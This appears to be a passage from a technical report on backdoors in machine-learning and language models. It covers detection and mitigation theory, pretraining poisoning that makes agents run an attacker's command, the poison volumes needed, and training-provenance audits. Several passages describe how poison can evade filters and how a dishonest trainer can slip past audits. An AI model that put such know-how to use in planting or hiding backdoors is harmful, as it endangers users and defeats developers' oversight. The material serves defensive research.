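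For the 99-question rule, if the backdoor may change one answer in 100,000, each batch has 20,000 examples, and a prediction from a batch of clean examples is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With 2,000 votes, the detector uses 40 million labeled examples, wrongly rejects a clean pair at most 1% of the time, and misses a trigger at most about 2% of the time. It wins at least 98.5% of games, and no detector can guarantee more than 99.95%. This win rate overstates how useful the detector would be in practice, because the game includes a trigger half the time. Real triggers are rare, so a 1% false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than detected triggers.

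The attacker's side of the theorem uses a set of d inputs on which the class can produce any pattern of answers. The attacker picks a random pattern as the original and flips only the answer on the trigger. A random pattern with one flipped answer is still random, so the defender learns nothing from the function.

### How rare must a trigger be in a large network?

Christiano and colleagues don't apply the theorem to neural networks, but other learning theorists have shown that a network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If the two are equal, the largest model in the gibberish experiment has a VC dimension of 13 billion. The theorem then guarantees even an 85% win rate only if the backdoored and original models differ on at most one input in 1.3 trillion. Each vote would take about 260 billion labeled examples, roughly the number of tokens that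 model trained on, and the detector would need around a thousand votes. If the models may differ on one input in 13 billion, an attacker can limit the defender to a 50% win rate in the worst case.

These figures are pessimistic because VC dimension describes the hardest distribution and the hardest function in the class, and networks often learn real tasks from far fewer examples than it suggests.

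Rarity is also easier to achieve than the other condition, that the trigger must be an ordinary draw from D. Any particular page of text turns up less than once in a trillion pages, so a backdoor that responds only to that page would be rare enough. But an attacker who uses SUDO in angle brackets chose it because ordinary text hardly ever contains it. The detector might still catch this trigger, since a model relearned from ordinary inputs would be trained without examples of the trigger's effect. However, the theorem limits the relearned model's mistakes only on typical inputs, and an attacker who chooses the trigger can look for an unusual input on which relearned models make mistakes anyway.

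### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues replace it with any efficient learning algorithm for the class, meaning one that turns random labeled examples into an accurate rule in polynomial time. The rest of the detector stays the same, and about 200 ln(1/δ) votes are enough to keep its failure rate below δ. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if the attacker can change only a small enough fraction of answers.

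The proof that nobody can efficiently defend all polynomial-size circuits uses two cryptographic tools. One is indistinguishability obfuscation, which also hides some of the static backdoors. The other is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. In the version used here, the attacker can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still gives the right output at every other input, but whoever holds it can't tell the output at the punctured input from a coin toss.

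The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that contains the whole key to a pseudorandom function. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that contains a key punctured at the trigger, with the wrong answer for the trigger written in. No efficient defender can tell them apart, and the argument uses a third program that has the punctured key and the right answer written in. This program behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable to an efficient defender. It differs from the backdoored program only in the written-in answer, and identifying the right answer would require distinguishing the pseudorandom function's output from a random bit.

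The backdoored and original functions differ on one input out of 2^n, where n is the number of bits in the input, or about one in 10^30 for 100-bit inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win at that rate, because a circuit described in a million bits belongs to a class with a VC dimension of at most a million, far less than 10^30. The attacker has an advantage here only because computing time is limited.

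The attacker also chose the original function, which is an obfuscated generator of random-looking answers that no customer would want. The theorem rules out a defense that works on every circuit, but it doesn't show that an attacker can hide a trigger in a given loan classifier. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, though it could produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the unpunctured key could easily detect the trigger, so knowing how a model was made can make a defense possible when access to the model alone doesn't.

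### Defending faster than learning

A defender doesn't have to relearn the function when it is a decision tree. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, following branches until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Christiano and colleagues' detector follows the suspicious input to its leaf and rejects the input if the path checked too many different bits.

For trees with at most 1,000 leaves, uniformly random inputs, and a target failure rate of 1%, the detector rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more bits. A random input reaches a given leaf at that depth with probability at most 1 in 131,072, so 1,000 such leaves would together receive less than 1% of clean inputs.

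A trigger has a long path because the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both. If the trigger's two paths check a and b bits, these inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. That fraction can't exceed ε, so with ε below one in 10 billion, a and b must add up to at least 34. Because the trigger is random, its path in the original tree checks 16 bits or fewer in at least 99% of cases, and in those cases its path in the backdoored tree must check at least 18.

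The test takes about as long as running the tree once, while any learning algorithm would need many labeled examples. Christiano and colleagues call a defense like this mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. They don't know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and their only proof that such classes exist uses artificial examples built from random functions.

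Their colleague Thomas Read found an obstacle to extending the idea to logical formulas. Checking each gate for combinations of signals that it would hardly ever receive on random inputs can miss the trigger. Read wrote a formula that differs from a simple two-variable one on a single input, yet every gate in it receives every combination on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting this formula in a simpler form does expose the trigger.

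### Correcting a faulty calculator

The alternative to detecting a backdoor is to make it irrelevant. Goldwasser and colleagues took this approach in 2024, starting from a 1980s technique for using programs that are sometimes wrong. Two of them had also worked on the 2022 proofs of undetectable backdoors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo some number, as on a clock face, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three calls is wrong 15% of the time, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 45%, however the errors overlap. The result is therefore right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with a new u each time and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error as small as the user likes. Even if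 each result is right only 55% of the time, 1,001 repetitions reduce the chance of error to less than 0.1%. Calling the program directly on an input it gets wrong would give the same wrong answer every time.

The errors in this example are random. An attacker who knew that someone would ask for x + y could corrupt every sum that has x as its first number, a tiny share of all sums, and the first call would always fail. The defense therefore needs each question, taken by itself, to be uniformly random. For addition, the defender can pick two random numbers r and s, ask for (x + r) + (y + s) and for r + s, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each question is then a random pair of numbers, so an attacker who corrupts 15% of all sums, whichever they choose, makes each call fail only 15% of the time. Both calls are right at least 70% of the time, and the majority answer over 101 repetitions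 is wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

A problem is random self-reducible when you can compute the answer to any particular question from the answers to random questions of the same kind. A defender can use a backdoored model to answer the random questions because the model has to be accurate on average. The attacker can choose which questions the model gets wrong, but it can't get many wrong.

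### Cleaning a whole model, or one answer

Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for two kinds of mitigator. A global mitigator produces an entire clean model, while a local mitigator takes one input and returns one clean answer, which can take much less computation. In both cases the output must be accurate, and its distribution must be nearly the same as if it came from a randomly drawn "canonical" model, meaning one the defender would be happy to use, such as the result of an honest training run. The attacker's choice among accurate models therefore has almost no effect on the output. The mitigator doesn't have to give the correct answer on every input, since honest models make mistakes too.

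Parity functions give a simple example of global mitigation. A parity function says whether a secret set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Cryptographers believe that learning the secret set from noisy random examples is infeasible, but it is easy with access to a model that is right 90% of the time. To test whether bit 7 belongs to the set, the defender runs the model on a random input, then again with bit 7 flipped. The two outputs should differ exactly when bit 7 is in the set. Each input is random when taken alone, so the model is wrong on each at most 10% of the time, and the comparison is right at least 80% of the time. By repeating the test enough times for every bit and taking majority votes, the defender learns the whole set and can discard the suspect model.

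The general theorem covers functions that are sums of a limited number of parities, each with a weight of magnitude at least τ. These include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few input bits. Any accurate model must contain the same heavy parities, with or without a backdoor. The mitigator finds them by querying the model, then estimates their weights from clean labeled examples, so only the choice of parities comes from the suspect model.

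For some of these functions, mitigation takes far less computation than the best known way of learning from scratch. With inputs of 1,024 bits and functions that combine at most 10 bits at a time, known learning algorithms take on the order of 10^30 steps, while the mitigator takes polynomial time. But for this class, the theorem applies to a suspect model only if the model is wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million.

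Local mitigation works for predictions that are close to a linear function of n numbers. To correct the prediction at an input x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through x*, queries the model at both, and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the value at x*. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The mitigator needs no clean examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about n examples.

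The two points are hard to choose. Each must look like a uniformly random input, and in many dimensions nearly all of the space is far from any given point. If the inputs fill a 100-dimensional ball centered at x*, half of the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. The two points are therefore far from x* and close to each other, so extending a line from them to x* magnifies small errors. The basic theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 100, a house-price model would have to be within $5 on most houses for the mitigator to guarantee answers within $10,000, and the attacker could still choose where in that range an answer fell.

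A refined version assumes that any noise in the true labels is harmless and uses some clean examples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias. The magnification then grows as about $n^{9/10}$ instead of n. The answers are also right on average, so an attacker can't push the prediction for one house systematically up or down. For polynomials, the mitigator uses more points on the line, but the errors can grow as fast as n raised to a multiple of the degree. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

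### What the defender has to assume

These guarantees have two conditions. First, the suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labeled examples. Second, the true labels must follow one of the structured patterns, with inputs spread uniformly over the space. The attacker may choose the model but doesn't control the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues treat the second condition as the one security assumption because the defender usually can't verify it.

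Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that no mitigator can beat retraining for every distribution, so some assumption about the distribution is necessary. Suppose a mitigator did work for every distribution, and the suspect model always gave the correct label. Someone without the model could collect a moderately large set of labeled examples and run the mitigator as if that set were the whole distribution, answering each of its queries to the model by looking up the label. The mitigator would return a rule that was accurate on the set, and a rule that is accurate on a large enough sample is accurate in general. The model would therefore add nothing to what the examples already provide.

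Mitigation is still possible for an arbitrary distribution, because the defender can always train a new model and ignore the suspect one, but it is then no easier than training a new model. The argument covers only defenders with black-box access, and it doesn't apply when the inputs are uniform, because a finite set of examples is a very uneven sample of a large space.

### Why averaging over nearby inputs can fail

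Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, is easier to apply than self-reduction because it needs no structure in the labels. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture on defenses by one of the designers of the oblivious mitigators, explains its guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a fraction p of the noisy copies get the same answer, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

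$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is about 0.64.

This guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is right. A malicious trainer who wants a particular input misclassified can corrupt the model's answers on everything near it. The model's overall accuracy barely changes because those inputs are such a small share of the population. The noisy copies then agree on the wrong answer, and the more thoroughly the trainer has corrupted the region, the larger the certified radius. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, other researchers showed in 2024 that an attacker can do this by data poisoning alone.

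Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest vendor. The vendor might sell tax evaders a tiny change to their filing that gets it approved. Smoothing can stop this if the noise is much larger than the change and the model classifies similar filings correctly. The vendor might instead put certain people on a secret list whose filings always pass, and smoothing doesn't help if the model also approves all similar filings. Self-reduction would work against both attacks, because it queries the model on random filings from the whole population, and the vendor can't corrupt many of those without making the detector noticeably inaccurate. But it would work only if fraud followed a simple formula.

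### Who chooses what

The two frameworks give the attacker different powers.

| | Runtime detection game | Mitigation without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data and the true function | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input under attack | The referee, at random | The attacker |
| What the defender has | The model's full description and random inputs that the model itself labels | Only the model's answers, and for some methods clean labeled examples |
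| True labels | Match a function in the class exactly | May contain noise |
| What counts as success | Telling whether this input triggers a backdoor, which amounts to knowing the original model's answer | An accurate answer that hardly depends on which accurate model the attacker supplied |

Neither framework works if the attacker chooses both the trigger and the distribution. In the game, an attacker who picks the trigger can make the clean and backdoored cases look the same. In mitigation, if the attacker could also pick the distribution, the defender would gain nothing over retraining.

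The mitigation framework makes a more realistic assumption about what the attacker controls in most real attacks. Someone who poisons web pages or sells a backdoored classifier chooses the trigger but has little control over what web users or loan applicants are like. However, the framework's proofs cover only simple functions, while the detection theorems cover any class of functions that an algorithm can learn.

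### Extending the theory to neural networks

Goldwasser and colleagues left it to later work to find broader families of random self-reducible real data and to exploit the architecture and weights of neural networks. In an April 2026 lecture on the subject, Vafa still listed as open how well this kind of cleaning works in practice and whether one could combine it with smoothing. He also asked whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense.

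The last question matters most for chatbots. A defender can easily rephrase a user's question, but the rephrased versions all have the same meaning, so asking them is closer to smoothing than to self-reduction. A backdoor triggered by a topic would affect every version. Self-reduction would require unrelated, ordinary-looking questions whose answers together determine the answer to the original one. Arithmetic allows this, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a request to summarize a contract.

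Christiano and colleagues propose a detection method that might suit networks better than relearning the model hundreds of times. The defender draws one random function from those close to the suspect model, with closer ones more likely, and rejects a suspicious input if the function and the model disagree on it. The backdoored and original models are so similar that nearly the same functions are close to both, so the drawn function usually gives the original model's answer. The guarantee is weaker than the voting detector's by only a logarithmic factor. For a network, one might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the weights, which requires no retraining from scratch. The defender can also check whether functions drawn this way for a particular model are accurate enough for the test to be informative. Christiano and colleagues suggest this method as a direction for research and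 report no experiments with it.

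## Does control of the training data and process give defenders an advantage?

Most of the defenses so far start from a finished model. A developer who trained the model also has the training data, code and settings, while an outsider who posts poisoned web pages can influence only a few of the training examples. How much this advantage helps depends on whether the developer can recognize the poisoned examples and whether the developer is the suspected attacker.

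### What poisoning can install, a defender can learn

Signature backdoors work because only the attacker can produce triggers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons data can't get the same protection.

Kaneko describes a backdoor by its trigger rule, a function that outputs 1 on triggers and 0 on everything else. If the only trigger is a single word, a defender can block it, but if any text in a certain style is a trigger, the supply of triggers is endless and the defender needs to recover the rule itself.

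The argument uses a narrow definition of poisoning, in which the backdoor's rule V enters training only through the labels. The attacker supplies a set S of m examples, drawn independently from a distribution D, and labels each example x with V(x). A label of 1 means the example is paired with the malicious output. Nothing else in training may depend on V, including the network's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers. The attacker may choose D to suit V and may even run the training, but the backdoor has to work on new inputs from D.

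Suppose training on S produces a backdoor that misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that the training procedure is then a learning algorithm for V. Let h(x) be 1 if the trained model fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq V(x)]\;\le\;\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\;\le\;\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

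A defender with m labeled examples of their own can follow the attacker's recipe to train a second backdoored model, then test whether an input is a trigger by checking whether that model's backdoor fires on it. If the recipe produces backdoors that miss 5% of triggers and fire on 1% of other inputs, the defender's test is wrong at most 5% of the time.

By the corollary, if an efficient algorithm can learn a trigger rule from examples, the defender can recover the rule with no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, the attacker can't install it by poisoning, because training on the poisoned data would itself be such an algorithm. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help the attacker. A defender who sees the whole prompt can read a key placed there, and a key in the weights could only have come from the labels. The corollary doesn't cover the cryptographic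 constructions, because they write the secret directly into the weights or the random numbers.

Kaneko's claim covers recovering a rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The definition also excludes attacks that train on one kind of input and use another, such as the disguised poison that defeated SPECTRE, where the attacker trained on a weakened trigger and attacked with the full one.

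Kaneko tested the corollary on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the learnable rule, an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. Under the hard rule, an input is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned a model to print a fixed phrase on triggers, and the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to say whether an input was a trigger. Both used the same number of labeled examples. The table gives the attacker's and defender's accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, where 0.5 is chance.

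| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

On the learnable rule, both sides started near chance with 10 triggers and improved together. On the hard rule, the attacker's models sorted 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorized the examples without finding the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short to make the hard rule a serious cipher, but Kaneko relies only on the rule being hard to learn with the usual training method. That is enough here because a poisoner has to work through that method, while a defender could also try others.

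Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

Kaneko's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The lemma takes only a few lines to prove, and the experiments need independent checking more than the theorem does.

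### Where would the defender's examples come from?

The corollary assumes the defender has labeled examples from D, which are hard to get in practice. An attacker who knows the rule can fill half of D with triggers, but a defender who samples ordinary traffic will see hardly any. If one query in a million carries a trigger, collecting 1,000 triggered examples takes about a billion queries, and someone still has to identify the 1,000 that produced wrong outputs. Kaneko's number lists avoid this problem because half of all random lists are triggers under either rule.

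Kaneko treats this as a separate question and suggests that defenders get triggers from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigating incidents. One experiment partly tests it. The trigger rules required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker to get within 5% error. Kaneko then removed the correct labels and used Piccolo, an existing search tool, to propose likely triggers, which the backdoored model labeled by firing or not firing. The defender needed no extra examples for rules with one or two strings, but roughly three times as many for rules with three to eight. At nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most did.

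That search had a large advantage because Kaneko set it to look for inputs that produced the backdoor's exact phrase. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does wouldn't know which output to look for.

The developer's position improves after an incident. If an AI agent runs a strange command on a customer's machine, a developer who kept the training data can search it for that command. The documents that contain it are the labeled examples that Kaneko's argument requires. But the search can find nothing. Souly and colleagues mention an attack by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model its response to a secret prompt, even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training text.

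### Can a developer find the poison by looking?

Before an incident, the developer has to find poisoned data without knowing what it looks like. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can do this in general.

In the setup, a referee draws N training examples, either all from a clean distribution or with some fraction from a backdoor distribution. The detector must determine which. Its error rate is the average of its false alarm and miss rates, so random guessing gives an error rate of one half. The theorem holds even for a detector that has all the training data and an exact description of the clean distribution, which is more than any developer has. It also requires the two distributions to be very different, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for some small β.

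Let |X| be the number of possible examples. When |X| is large, a detector whose error rate is at most α for every such pair of distributions needs at least about

$$N\;\approx\;\sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples. If |X| is infinite, no number is enough, and for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack that reduce it to guessing.

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly at random from a huge set, and poisoned examples are drawn the same way from a secret subset one-thousandth the size. A small sample from either looks like unrelated items. The only sign of the secret subset is that its items start to repeat sooner, after roughly as many draws as the square root of its size.

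With β = 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, the bound is 10^3,697 training examples for CIFAR-10, 10^942 for MNIST's handwritten digits, and a billion for Adult, a table of census records. Only Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, has a small bound, about 10.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when |X|, the number of possible examples, is small enough. If there were only ten possible examples and 10% of a set of 100,000 were poisoned, some detector would err less than once in ten million cases. If only 1% were poisoned, their result would guarantee nothing.

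The impossibility theorem covers every possible distribution of clean data, including ones that resemble random noise. Real photographs and text are much more regular, and a detector can exploit that regularity. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in particular settings. The theorem rules out a detector that assumes nothing about the data or the attacker, however much of the training data the defender holds.

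Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach the same conclusion from examples. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so the labels were still correct. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. They also found a natural trojan, a backdoor that nobody planted, in ImageNet models. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make the model answer "tennis ball".

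Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral Signatures relies on clusters, and Neural Cleanse relies on small triggers. Some other defenses assume that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones, which fails when the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. Certified defenses assume that the features worth learning appear in more examples than the attacker can poison.

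They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when the training set contains one more example with that feature. To illustrate this measure, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector uses an approximation that takes less computation. They defend the assumption by arguing that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would be the better backdoor, and a defense would have no basis for flagging the trigger instead.

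This argument is good for image classifiers, where a natural shortcut and a planted one both produce a wrong label. It is weaker for language models, because no natural feature of web text makes a model run a stranger's command. A developer therefore has good reason to care about a planted rule that does, even if the model learned other associations more strongly.

### How much poison does it take?

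Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share in the later, smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They had found the same with their gibberish backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones, and the amount of clean data made hardly any difference. Developers usually pick this data themselves, so it is harder for outsiders to reach.

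A later study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a more harmful backdoor, designed to make a model run an attacker's command, survives the training that follows pretraining. The researchers poisoned a 100-billion-token corpus and trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on it from scratch. They then put each model through clean instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning to make an agent that works on a computer's command line.

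The backdoor survived at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string placed in material the agent read. Without the trigger, it issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and its scores on standard benchmarks matched a clean model's.

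The attack nearly disappeared with far fewer documents. The table shows the results for the rare string in the largest model, with one training run at each level.

| Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Prompts on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| about 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The last two numbers are too close, and come from too few runs, to show more than that the backdoor was very weak but still present. So 250 documents is a fair estimate for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but a poor one for a harmful action that has to survive further training. Hu and colleagues also report that success rose with model size. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this suggests that larger models learn more from the same poison, but it doesn't show how many documents an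 attacker would need as the corpus grows with the model.

Attackers also have to post far more documents than they need in the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that a poisoned comment posted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. At that rate, getting 250 documents in takes about 190,000 comments, which automated posting could manage. The 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million comments, and the 500,000 that produced a strong agent backdoor would take nearly 400 million.

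If a filter removes a share r of the poison, the attacker must post 1/(1 − r) times as much to get the same amount through. That is ten times as much if the filter removes 90%, and a hundred times if it removes 99%. Filtering can also tolerate more false positives than runtime detection. A runtime detector that flags 1% of ordinary queries annoys users, but a developer who discards 1% of a web corpus loses very little. Filtering is therefore one precaution that can add more to the attacker's work than to the defender's.

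The value of r applies only to the poison the filter was built to catch. Hu and colleagues got much better results from documents that described the trigger rule in ordinary prose than from documents laid out as example conversations, which are easier to filter. An attacker who has read about the filter will write the kind of document it misses, and r may then be close to zero.

### What can training records rule out?

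Training provenance, meaning verifiable records of how a model was produced, narrows the routes by which a backdoor could have entered, without requiring anyone to recognize the poisoned data. Each kind of record covers different routes.

| How the backdoor got in | Record of the data | Replayed or proved training | Public random numbers | Voting over separate parts of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
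| An outsider poisons web pages | Helps find the pages afterward | No help, since the replay includes the poison | No help | Stops it if the poison is small enough |
| The trainer slips in extra poison | No help alone | Exposes it if the replay covers that stretch | No help | No help, since the trainer can poison every part |
| The trainer rigs the random numbers | No help | No help if the trainer supplied the numbers | Stops it | No help |
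| The trainer edits the finished weights | No help | Exposes it | No help | No help |

A developer can keep a verifiable record of the training data by computing a short fingerprint of every document, listing the fingerprints with each document's source and date, and publishing one fingerprint of the whole list. Any change to a document would change its fingerprint, so nobody could change the data later without being detected. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the gibberish experiment came in documents of 1,000 tokens, the fingerprints would take up about 8 gigabytes. The record lets the developer trace a bad document to its source, remove everything else from that source, and retrain. It also helps the developer follow Hu and colleagues' rule of thumb to prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight.

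A dishonest trainer can leave documents off the list of training documents, and nothing in the list will show it. They can also plant a poisoned page on the web, collect it with the rest of the data, and record it accurately.

An auditor can check that the listed data produced the weights by running the training again. The trainer fixes the data, its order, the code and the random numbers, and saves the weights at regular points. The auditor starts from one saved point, repeats the steps to the next, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Replaying everything takes as much computing as the original run, so an auditor would probably check a sample.

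Sampling works badly if the tampering is brief. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor replays ten at random. A trainer who tampered with 250 of them gets caught 94% of the time, but one who tampered with a single stretch gets caught 1% of the time. Tampering with a single stretch may be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-weight model halfway through its training and planted their language-switching backdoor in at most 300 more steps, about 0.2% of the full run. Further clean training weakened the backdoor only slowly. An auditor should therefore always replay the end of the run, where a backdoor has the least time to fade, and look closely at any stretch where the weights changed unusually much.

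Exact comparison is also difficult because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences, and a trainer can try to hide a small edit among them.

**Proved training.** To replay training, an auditor must see the data, which many companies would refuse to allow. With a cryptographic proof, the trainer instead publishes fingerprints of the inputs and a proof that the stated computation turns them into the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof with much less work than repeating the computation. However, producing the proof generally takes far more computing than the computation it certifies, which is a severe obstacle when training already uses most of a company's hardware.

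A valid proof of training covers only what the trainer declared, so it does not detect the rigged random numbers in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues.

Defenders can prevent rigged random numbers by taking the choice away from the trainer. The trainer first publishes fingerprints of the data and code. Then a source that nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw, supplies a short random number called a seed, and a standard algorithm expands it into all the random numbers the run needs. The fingerprints must come first because a trainer who already knew the seed could adjust the data to suit it. The trainer also mustn't be able to discard seeds they dislike, although doing so would gain them little here. Picking the best of a million seeds gives about 20 bits of influence. That is far too little for Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, which needs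 every output of the first layer to be almost exactly zero on the secret pattern.

Checking a fixed random layer takes almost no computation. The first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues' clothing-picture model has 256 rows of 784 numbers. A customer can regenerate all 200,704 numbers from the seed and compare them with the model's, without replaying any training. The regenerated layer probably still has secret patterns that would work as backdoors, but the trainer doesn't know them. The same check would defeat the random-features backdoor.

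Training changes an ordinary network's starting weights, so the customer can't check them directly against the public seed and also needs a replay or a proof. Public seeds also don't stop a trainer from editing the weights at the end, as in Sparse Backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a benign use for the same secret. The trainer can reveal it later to prove that they made the model. Anyone can check with two queries that the secret pattern and a blank input give unusually similar outputs, and nobody else could have found such a pattern. The proof doesn't show whether the trainer was honest, and a customer who asks for public random numbers rules it out.

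### Splitting the data and voting

Certified voting, in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer, is the one method here with a guarantee against poison that the developer never finds. A fixed rule, such as a fingerprint of each document, decides which part a document goes into, so a poisoned document can change only one vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so r poisoned documents can't change the result if

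$$2r\;<\;n_1-n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers. With 700 votes against 200, the answer is safe from any 249 poisoned documents, whatever they contain.

For the guarantee to cover the 250 documents that poisoned every model in the gibberish experiment, the gap has to exceed 500 votes. The developer therefore needs at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they must all agree. Each would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At the ratio Souly and colleagues used, about 20 tokens per weight, each model would have 26 million weights instead of 13 billion. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

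Voting can help in practice with far fewer parts, though without a useful guarantee. With 21 parts, each model could have about 600 million weights, the smallest size in the experiment. The original 250 poisoned documents would put about 12 in each part, far below the 100 that failed. An attacker would have to backdoor 11 of the 21 models. If each still takes about 250 documents, the attacker would need about 2,750 in total when they can predict which part each document will land in, and about 5,250 when they can't. Voting would therefore multiply the number of documents needed by 11 to 21, but the developer would give up a model more than 20 times as large. A filter that catches 95% of the poison would multiply the number by about 20 without shrinking the model, but only until the attacker learns to evade it.

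Image classifiers face the same trade-off. According to Khaddaj and colleagues, Levine and Feizi's 2021 voting method can certify a model against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping its accuracy competitive. They attribute this to rare cases, because a good model learns much of what it needs from only a handful of examples. A vote that discards anything learned from only a few documents will discard an attacker's trigger, but also a true fact that appears on only a few pages.

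The guarantee also assumes that the developer actually split the data, trained a separate model on each part and counted the votes. It protects the developer from strangers who poison web data. A customer who distrusts the developer is protected only if someone reruns the training of every model or proves that it was done as claimed.

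## Can looking inside a model expose a backdoor built to hide?

A customer who has a model's weights but no training records they trust can still examine its internal computations as it runs. Many defenders think this should be enough to expose a backdoor, because a model that behaves differently when a trigger is present must detect the trigger, and that computation must leave a causal trace.

### Why a trace must exist, and why it may not help

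The first half of this argument, that a trigger must change the model's internal activity, is nearly a proof. An LLM processes a prompt in layers, and each layer works only with the numbers, called activations, that the previous layer produced. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one contains the trigger. If their activations matched at any layer, they would match at every later layer, and the answers would be the same. Because the trigger changes the answer, the activations must differ at every layer. The undetectability proofs don't contradict this, because they concern only static detection.

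However, any two different prompts produce different activations, so the defender has to recognize a difference that reveals a trigger without knowing what the trigger is. Finding that difference may take too much computation, as it does in the obfuscated programs that Christiano and colleagues describe. An attacker may also be able to train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs resemble its normal ones.

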